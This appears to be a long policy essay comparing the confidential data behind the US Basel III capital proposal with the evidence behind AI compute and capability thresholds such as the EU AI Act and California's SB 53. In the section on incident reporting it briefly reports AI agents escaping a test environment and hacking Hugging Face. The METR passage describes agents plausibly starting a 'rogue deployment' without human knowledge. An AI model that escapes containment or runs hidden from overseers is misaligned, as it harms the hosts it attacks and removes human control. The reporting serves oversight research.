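On 12 September 2023, six associations accused the agencies of breaking the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies make rules. The act requires an agency to give notice of a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. It does not expressly require the agency to publish its data, but federal appeal courts have interpreted it as requiring this, reasoning that people can't comment usefully on a rule if they can't see its technical basis.

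The associations' letter, the Bank Policy Institute's *Request for Re-Proposal of Regulatory Capital Rule* (2023), relies mainly on these decisions:

- In 2007, in a case about truck drivers' working hours, the court held that an agency must identify and release the technical studies and data it used. The agency had not explained in time how its model of crash risk worked.
- In 1983, in a case about lead in petrol, the court held that an agency must explain its assumptions and methods, and defend them if someone challenges them.
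- In 2006, in a case about the boards of mutual funds, the court held that an agency which leaves out critical facts must disclose them and then allow further comment.
- In 2009, in a railway case, the court considered when a final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning a result that interested parties could have anticipated.

The mutual-fund case is the closest to an impact study, because the missing material was about the rule's cost. But the associations accepted that some data were confidential. They did not ask for any bank's return, and wrote that the agencies could anonymise or aggregate the confidential data.

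Most of the associations' examples had nothing to do with impact studies. One was the number 15, which the operational-risk formula multiplies by a bank's average yearly losses. The agencies said it allowed for unusually large losses but published no analysis showing how they arrived at it. In the earlier example of a bank that loses an average of €200 million a year, replacing the 15 with a 10 would lower the requirement from €1.84 billion to €1.61 billion. The associations also asked for the analysis behind a factor of 0.65 for some derivatives risks, the doubling of a parameter for securitisations, and several claims that rested only on the agencies' "supervisory experience".

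An impact study can show what it costs to use 15 instead of 10, but not why 15 is right. Publishing every return would therefore have left most of the letter unanswered. For many of these numbers, the agencies had started from what the Committee agreed in Basel, where some figures, such as the 72.5% output floor, were compromises between countries. This is awkward under American law because a negotiated compromise explains where a number came from but does not give it a technical basis.

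### What the banks already knew

The associations that complained about secret data represented the banks that had supplied much of it. Schroeder (2023), in *US banks say regulators broke law*, lists JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup among the lenders behind the letter. Each large bank knew what it had reported and could work out how the proposal would affect it. The associations also pooled their members' figures. According to WatersTechnology's *Regulators’ FRTB estimates based on faulty premise*, ISDA and the securities industry's association collected market-risk data from all eight American G-SIBs and found that market-risk requirements could more than double if banks gave up internal models.

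This weakens any claim that the largest banks could not judge the cost to themselves, but it doesn't show that the agencies had met their duty. A bank that knows its own return doesn't know how the agencies adjusted it, what they assumed where data were missing, or how they got from the returns to 16%. The returns also don't contain the reason for the 15. And everyone has the right to comment, including a home builder, an economist or a group that wanted higher capital requirements, none of whom had supplied data or could see the banks' returns.

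The banks also benefited from confidentiality. It protected their business secrets, and the resulting lack of public evidence gave them a ground for attacking the rule. That benefit does not make their legal objection any weaker.

### A second data collection

The agencies proposed the 2023 rule before collecting better data, whereas in 2005 they had delayed their Basel II rule to study the banks' returns first. On 20 October 2023 they extended the comment period from 30 November to 16 January 2024, and the Federal Reserve (2023) asked the affected banks for new returns and promised to publish summaries.

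Under the terms in the Federal Reserve's *Policy Impact Survey*, participation was voluntary and the Federal Reserve would keep individual responses confidential as far as the law allowed. It estimated that each response would take 320 hours of work, or about 10,000 hours in total for the 32 banks that eventually supplied nearly complete data. These banks held about 96% of the combined assets of all bank holding companies with more than $100 billion each.

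The workbook had dozens of tables. To complete it, a bank in effect had to restate its whole financial position and recent income as if the proposal were already in force, according to Mayer Brown's *Cart Before Horse* (2023). The Federal Reserve wanted to know how the proposal and certain alternatives would affect RWA, according to Regulatory Report's *Fed launches data collection on large bank capital proposal to clarify effects* (2023). Banks could also submit the same workbook as a public comment on the rule. A bank could therefore use one form both as evidence and as an argument against the proposal, which is a good reason to check it for exaggeration.

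This collection fixed the main defect of the 2021 returns, because banks now calculated the effect of the actual US proposal. But their data were due on 16 January 2024, the day the comment period closed, so nobody outside the agencies could have read even a summary in time to comment on it.

Earlier in October the associations had asked for a full public study followed by a new proposal, as the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. In January Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed would release its analysis but not the full results, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Quantitative Impact Study on Basel III Endgame Rule* (2024). The Chamber objected that summary results without the method would be insufficient, but acknowledged that Barr and Fed chair Jerome Powell had promised to publish the findings for comment before any final rule.

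By then the proposal was in serious trouble. Latham & Watkins' *Barr Speech on the Basel Endgame* (2024) counts 356 commenters, of whom more than 97% opposed the proposal or raised substantial concerns. The law firm counted only the letters it considered important, so the percentage may not hold for all commenters. Still, 300 of the 356 were not banks, so the opposition extended well beyond the firms that would have had to raise capital.

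### From an increase to a cut

On 10 September 2024 Barr outlined a softer version that would have raised the CET1 requirement of G-SIBs by 9%. The agencies never issued it as a formal proposal.

In March 2026 the agencies issued three new proposals, which formally rescind the one from 2023, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 version, introduced them as vice chair for supervision. The first would adopt the final Basel III standards, the second would change the G-SIB surcharge, and the third would change the standardised approach for other banks. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the full Basel III rules would be mandatory only for banks with more than $700 billion in assets, instead of $100 billion.

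*Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, projects the effect on the nine largest and most international banks. The Basel III part would raise their CET1 requirement by 1.4% and the surcharge part would lower it by 3.8%, a net fall of 2.4%. Changes to the stress tests, which set part of each large bank's buffer, would lower it by another 2.4%.

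| Stage | Banks | Change in CET1 requirement | Banks' data made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, July 2023 | Above $100bn in assets | +16% | None of the returns, only estimates from them |
| The same | Largest banks | +19% | The same |
| Outline, September 2024 | G-SIBs | +9% | Still no totals from the 2023 collection |
| Basel III proposal, March 2026 | Nine largest | +1.4% | Totals from 32 banks |
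| With the surcharge proposal | Nine largest | −2.4% | The same |
| With stress-test changes | Nine largest | −4.8% | The same, plus stress-test totals |

News reports in 2026 compared the last row with the second. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, compares the cut with the 19% increase. But the 4.8% includes the effect of two other reforms. The increase from the Basel III parts alone shrank from 19% to 1.4%, which is still a large drop. The change in requirements also varies widely among the nine banks, with a standard deviation of about 8.7% according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2026), so requirements would probably rise at some of them.

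The memo projects a fall of 3.0% before the stress-test changes for banks just below the top group, and a fall of 7.8% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets.

The new data probably had little to do with this. The agencies used the 2023 returns to estimate the effect of the new proposals, but the returns could not show whether requirements ought to rise by 19% or fall by 5%. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the failure of the first proposal to opposition in Congress, the industry and the Federal Reserve's own board.

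In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, asked how the lower requirements would affect the likelihood of bank failures. Missaka Warusawitharana, a staff member, replied that the changes could raise it "by an immaterial amount" and that capital would stay within the range found to be optimal in published research. The case for safety thus rested largely on academic studies that anyone can read and dispute, and the confidential returns supported the cost estimates.

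Comments closed on 18 June 2026. The associations again responded with an impact study of their own members, and argued that American requirements would remain meaningfully higher than the Basel standard. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the Basel III and surcharge rules shortly, but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). As a result, no court has ruled on whether the 2023 proposal broke the law.

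### What the published totals allow

The totals came out with the new proposals, more than two years after the banks' deadline but in time for the public to comment. The Federal Reserve's *Description of Special Collection Aggregate Release* (2026) explains how they work. The Federal Reserve took the workbook that banks had filled in and put the sum of all the banks' answers in almost every cell. To protect individual banks, it applied four rules:

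1. It leaves a cell blank if fewer than four banks reported a figure other than zero.
2. It leaves a cell blank if a few banks are so large that the others hardly affect the total.
3. It blanks some further cells so that nobody can work out a hidden figure by subtraction. If a total is 90 and two of its three parts are 50 and 30, the missing part must be 10, so a second part has to go as well.
4. It rounds dollar amounts to the nearest $100 million.

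This is far more detail than the Basel Committee gives. The Committee refuses to give researchers anything finer than its published averages. The extra detail also lets outsiders test individual numbers in the rule. If the totals include $400 billion of mortgages in one band of loan size relative to house value, anyone can calculate that raising that band's risk weight by ten percentage points adds $40 billion to risk-weighted assets.

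Converting the $40 billion into required capital is harder because each bank has its own buffer and surcharge. It would require $4.0 billion more capital at banks with a required ratio of 10%, but $5.2 billion at banks with a ratio of 13%, and the totals don't show which banks hold the mortgages. The agencies also adjusted the mid-2023 figures for later growth, and the release omits those adjustments. An outsider can therefore check whether the projected 1.4% is plausible, but can't reproduce it.

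Even so, the release meets much of the 2023 objection. The associations had asked for anonymised or aggregated data before the comment period, and they got it. But the data can't supply the missing reasons for a number such as the 15.

### Other ways to check confidential evidence

An independent body could see banks' confidential returns and repeat the agencies' calculations. The nearest American example is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For a report on the Basel negotiations, GAO read the American members' confidential briefing notes, talking points and analyses from 2011 to 2019. It issued a restricted report in December 2024 and later a public version without the American negotiating positions. An outside body can therefore examine confidential papers without making them public, but GAO does not describe recalculating any estimate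 from banks' returns.

Repeating a calculation also requires a record of its steps. GAO (2024) found that the Federal Reserve had little or no documentation of its analyses for 3 of 21 rules beyond the official notices. For the other 18, the documentation did not consistently discuss the data, the methods and how staff reached their conclusions. Even an auditor with access to the returns might therefore have been unable to trace the result.

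Regulators could also let vetted researchers work with the returns in a secure room and check the results before release. National statistical offices often do this with company data. The study of G-SIB window-dressing used bank-level data that could not leave BIS premises, so the practical arrangements exist, but one of its authors worked for the Committee's Secretariat. Neither the Committee nor the US agencies appear to have opened impact-study returns to independent academics. Such researchers could look for errors that officials have no wish to find, although readers would have to trust the researchers much as they now trust the agencies.

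Synthetic data would avoid the need for access. A statistician creates records of imaginary banks that resemble the real ones on average, and anyone may download them. This can work for a survey of 50,000 households, but it works poorly for nine very large banks, because each is unlike the others. A file that includes a bank with JPMorgan's size and mix of business reveals JPMorgan, while a file without one will give the wrong result for a rule whose effect depends heavily on JPMorgan. There is no sign that bank regulators have tried synthetic data for an impact study.

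The Federal Reserve has recently gone furthest in opening its methods to the public while keeping banks' data confidential. In September 2026 its board voted 6 to 1 to seek public comment every year on the models and scenarios in its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Doing the same for an impact study would mean publishing the formulas, the assumptions for missing data and the computer code, perhaps with data for a few invented banks to run through it. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the method without seeing any bank's returns, but they could not find mistakes in the returns. Openness carries a risk in a stress test, because a bank that knows the model can arrange its business to score well. That risk is much smaller in an impact study, because the result does not set any bank's requirement.

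## AI thresholds and the confidential evidence now behind them

American bank regulators had years of confidential returns when they proposed their 16% increase. The officials who wrote the first AI thresholds had only public information and outsiders' estimates of how much computation the leading models had used. Two compute thresholds are now in force. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and state laws in the US start at 10^26. Developers also set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

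### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A developer can work out the total from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 chips together perform 10^19 operations a second. They reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

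EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. The European Commission said at the time that it would capture the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and outside researchers put it at about 2 × 10^25. If they had overestimated it by a factor of four, GPT-4 would have fallen below the threshold.

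A model that passes the European threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave no derivation for it. No known model had yet used that many operations, so the order targeted the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses the same number.

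SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it also has a revenue threshold. The heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. A California State Assembly committee analysis explains that these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The revenue threshold has a practical advantage because accountants already audit a company's revenue, while nobody audits its training compute.

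New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Other definitions use spending instead of or alongside compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes one that covers models costing about $100 million to train, and a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The updated FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would set a federal floor for AI legislation, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

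The EU and California compute thresholds measure slightly different things. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.) The recitals of the EU act also mention computation used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to have an older model write training data for it. The European total is 1.1 × 10^26, while the Californian total could be 8 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold.

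Both laws also count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although the 8-bit operation takes roughly half as much work. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore roughly double its operation count in the same time on the same chips.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Unlike a compute threshold, which can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, a capability threshold applies once somebody has tested the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

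Most such thresholds rest on experts' judgement about which abilities would make a disaster much more likely. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained one whose derivation outsiders could follow. It concerned AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, measured in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computation. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such growth in a single year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Outsiders could not check the 35-fold estimate, and the derivation includes no reason why two years' progress in one year is dangerous but one and a half years' is not.

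SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them set the levels. A company can therefore comply with the law using a threshold that another company would consider reckless, and can later change it.

It is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the result can depend on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the test allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that no model could finish the task with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests at 10 million tokens would have reported that its model could not finish it. Two developers with equally capable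 models could therefore report different results if they used different budgets, much as banks gave different risk weights to the same loan.

A small token budget also biases results downward. Long tasks use the most tokens, so they hit the limit first, and these tasks matter most for a threshold about dangerous abilities. An authority that wanted comparable answers would have to specify the token budget as well as the task.

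### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published rare evidence on how today's models compare with the American threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed on social media that the count includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the count that California's law uses.

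Outsiders have to estimate training compute indirectly. One common formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for any given token. Anthropic does not publish the total or active parameter counts of its models. Vladimir Nesov posts estimates of such figures on the forum LessWrong, based partly on the prices companies charge, their probable profit margins and how efficiently their chips run.

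Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which implies 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold. The day after Kaplan's post, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov lowered the guesses to about 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10^25, below the threshold. Neither change is large, but the total falls by a factor of four because the number of parameters counts twice in the calculation, as a bigger model also gets more tokens.

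The largest models may still be well above 10^26. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, and Nesov considers it consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, written before the disclosure, gives 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading model that was probably Mythos 5.

### What follows for a threshold set on public estimates

Suppose a regulator wants a rule to cover the five largest of six models and has only public estimates. It sets the threshold at 10^26. The table shows what happens if every estimate is four times too high.

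| Model | Public estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| B | 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| C | 3 × 10^26 | 0.75 × 10^26 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| E | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.3 × 10^26 |
| F | 0.8 × 10^26 | 0.2 × 10^26 |

The rule covers two models instead of five. The regulator could fix this by lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25, because the estimates still rank the models correctly. Uneven errors would also change the ranking. If the estimate for E is right and the others are four times too high, the rule covers A, B and E but misses C and D, although both have higher estimates than E. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 would still cover all five.

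The regulator can't see the right-hand column, so it doesn't know how far to lower the threshold or which models it is missing.

In California, a shortfall like this affects which models the law covers more than which companies. One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a model that used 7 × 10^25 operations is not one. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and would cover the same model.

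Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computation, a problem that better estimates would not solve. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 reduce the computation needed by about a factor of three. On that guess, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations before them would now take 10^26, and after another such improvement about 3 × 10^25. A fixed threshold would then miss a model that it once covered. The legislature partly foresaw this. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

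The disclosure also affects proposals to slow AI development by international agreement, many of which depend on monitoring large groups of chips. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, more groups of chips are big enough to train one, including some that nobody monitors. BackslashN called this "really bad news" for such proposals, and another commenter in the same discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter.

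### The case for keeping compute

Nesov answers that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. If a model as capable as Fable 5.0 still takes 10^26 operations with the newest methods, and its successors take more, a threshold at that level continues to cover the models that matter most.

Defenders can also point out that a compute threshold was meant to determine which developers have to test their models for danger and report on them, not to measure the danger itself. For that purpose, it is enough that few companies can afford a large training run. Kaplan himself still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

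The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must weigh each year when it considers whether the definitions need to change. One criterion favours compute: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them. They can do so from the planned number of operations, but not from a test of capability. The department should also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, which counts against compute because Nesov's revision suggests that outsiders can't verify it reliably.

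The main alternative under discussion also has weaknesses. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss figures and a list of the proposal's drawbacks.

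The most serious drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research is done by AI.

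Compute still seems the best available way to decide which developers to question, because the alternatives are harder to predict or compare. The evidence against a threshold of 10^26 is stronger than the evidence against using compute at all. If the aim is to cover every frontier model, that threshold is already too high. How far to lower it depends on how many less capable models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, which only the developers know.

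### Who already reports to whom

Several arrangements already give an official or independent body evidence that developers do not publish.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who receives the evidence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers above 10^25, by law; signatories follow the Code | European AI Office | Summaries where they help to manage risk |
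| SB 53, risks from internal use | Large frontier developers, by law | California's Office of Emergency Services | No publication required |
| SB 53, safety incidents | All frontier developers, by law | The same office | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| UK testing | Developers that agree | AISI | Trends and selected results |
| METR's risk report | Four companies, voluntarily | METR | Findings, after companies clear confidential evidence |
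| US rule proposed in 2024 | Developers above 10^26 | Commerce Department | Never took effect |

#### Reports required by law

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, describing the model, the risks they considered, their test results and why they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's duties bind every developer that offers a model covered by the act in the EU. The Office can demand documentation that includes training compute, so it can obtain this figure from American, European and Chinese developers, which no American state can do in practice.

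The Office collects this information to enforce the act. The act does not require the Office to publish how the models are distributed around 10^25, or to use the information to test whether that threshold is right.

California receives two kinds of report. One is a summary of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which the developer normally sends to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these summaries from public records requests. It does not prescribe standards for the assessments, so each company chooses its own method, and an official who wanted to add the summaries together would find that the companies had assessed different things.

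Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow, and several kinds of incident count only if they involve death or bodily injury. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A yearly summary of such reports could show few or no incidents in a year that had serious ones.

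Definitions and deadlines also differ between New York, California and the EU, so report totals from the three would not be comparable. New York's law allows 72 hours for a report, while California and the EU Code set deadlines by severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

California may soon ask for more. On 18 November 2026 the state recommended mandatory independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and insight into how far AI automates AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these recommendations would need legislation. State law does not currently require developers to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

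*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules, since policymakers who act early may entrench bad policy and those who wait may act too late. That is a good reason to collect reports, but the reports must be comparable to help policymakers choose a threshold.

The American rule proposed in September 2024 came closer to a standard return. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted quarterly reports from companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months, and from owners of very large computing clusters. It would have followed up with questions about test results and security. The bureau never finished the rule, and the executive order behind it was revoked in January 2025. The rule would have covered only companies under American jurisdiction and above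 the threshold, so a regulator couldn't have learned from the returns whether the threshold should have been lower.

#### Tests by government institutes

AISI runs its own tests, some on models that developers have not yet released. This avoids the problem of each company choosing its own method, and resembles the Basel Committee's practice of giving banks test portfolios. AISI's published cybersecurity trends draw on 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. But developers take part by agreement, and the tests measure capability without showing how much computation produced it.

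An international network of government institutes has also run joint tests. The first, in 2024, used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. The test let the institutes compare their methods, but they did not need or pool confidential evidence from developers.

#### METR's reports across companies

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, has come closest to a confidential study of several developers at once. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

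The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what confidential evidence METR published. In the public report, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

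A later assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at a single company, Anthropic, went less smoothly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

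Pooling data from several companies might have helped here, because an average need not reveal any one company's secrets, while Anthropic's are easy to recognise in a report about Anthropic alone. With only four companies, though, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the other three. A total for four AI developers would have just enough contributors to pass the Federal Reserve's rules for its bank totals, but could still fail them if one or two companies dominated it.

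### No common return

None of these arrangements pools comparable data from developers in several countries to test a threshold. The AI Office can demand compute figures from developers around the world, but uses them to enforce a threshold already set in law. METR has combined evidence from four companies, but all were American and the subject was rogue agents. AISI gives different developers' models the same tests, but does not relate the results to training compute.

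The gap will matter within weeks, because California's technology department must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider input from academics, industry and others, but the law doesn't require developers to report their training compute to it in a standard form. For the largest developers' models, it will have to rely on outside estimates and whatever companies choose to disclose, such as Kaplan's statement about most of one company's models.

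## A Basel-style data exercise for AI thresholds, worked through

Several authors have proposed modelling AI governance on financial regulation. Most of their plans focus on who should set the rules and how strict the safeguards should be, with less attention to testing the effects of a numerical threshold before anyone adopts it.

### Proposals based on financial regulation

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards and might also monitor whether countries applied them. It was modeled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets and monitors standards against money laundering. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study posted on LessWrong, examined the Basel accords mainly to inform possible standards for AI and biosecurity. After a scandal over the chatbot Grok, Tech Policy Press'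 *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* suggested a forum like the Basel Committee for online safety regulators, so that multinational companies could no longer play one country's regulator off against another's.

The most detailed plan comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which adapts six parts of Basel III to the AI systems that developers use internally. Developers, outside testers and government institutes would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a national coordinator. Each report would include three measures, which together determine how much extra testing and control a system needs. The one closest to risk-weighted assets is "effective compute-at-risk":

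compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 scores 10^25. If its developer connects it to more of the company's systems and its reach rises to 0.8, the score quadruples, although the model is the same. The second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' access. An hour with the model's full internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary user access, though Mehta calls these weights placeholders. The third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

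Mehta also raises most of the objections. Developers could choose flattering values for autonomy and reach, as banks have done with their models, so the plan includes standard tables for both and would publish the developer's figure beside the standard one. Auditing would be harder than at a bank. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a false entry tends to show up elsewhere in the accounts, but there is no similar equation for checking a model's capability. Markets also don't constantly reprice an AI company's risk as they do a bank's. Mehta concedes that ratios and buffers might therefore look rigorous while giving false assurance, and says a pilot should test the measures before anyone relies on them.

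That is a fair answer, but the proposed pilot consists mainly of simulated emergencies, such as an insider stealing a model. These would show how fast people respond, but not which developers' models a given threshold covers.

Companies have also proposed measures. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put forward three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computation. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could use them. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their pretraining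 loss, which Kaplan describes as data that developers rarely share.

### Three companies, three measures of the same thing

Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the calculation. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. None of the work reached level 5, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher.

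Google DeepMind used a different unit, the code change. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. OpenAI reported that its agents, working on their own, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

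One company could truthfully report 46%, 26% and 12% in the same month, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. Whether Anthropic is ahead of Google depends on what counts as "steering". If giving a general instruction counts, all of Anthropic's work needed a person, compared with 88% at Google, which puts Anthropic behind. If it doesn't, the Anthropic figure is 74%, which puts it ahead. Neither comparison allows for the difference between research tasks and code changes.

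Estimates of productivity have the same problem. Anthropic estimated that to double the overall speed of progress, AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough. On that guess, a fourfold gain in staff speed would nearly double the speed of progress, while on Anthropic's estimate a fourfold gain in "productivity" would have a much smaller effect. "Productivity" probably means something different in each calculation.

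Oversight figures can mislead even when the unit is clear. Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August. A lower number next year could mean the agents behaved better or that the monitor missed more.

### Designing one exercise

The exercise below is an illustration that applies the Basel Committee's methods to AI. No government or institute has proposed it, and its developers, models and results are fictional.

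Before collecting any data, the organisers should settle on the question, which here is which existing models would be covered by a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and which by a given test score. How dangerous a model must be before a rule applies is a separate decision, like how large a loss a bank should be able to survive.

The sample includes every company that trained a model with more than 10^24 operations in the past year. Each company reports all the models above that level that it has released or uses internally. This cutoff is a tenth of the European threshold, so the data can also show what a lower threshold would add, which data collected under the American rule proposed in 2024 could not.

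**The return.** It has three parts.

The return lists training compute on separate lines for the original training run, later training, and synthetic data generation, with a separate column for operations on 8-bit numbers. Officials can then work out the totals for both the European and Californian thresholds from the same return.

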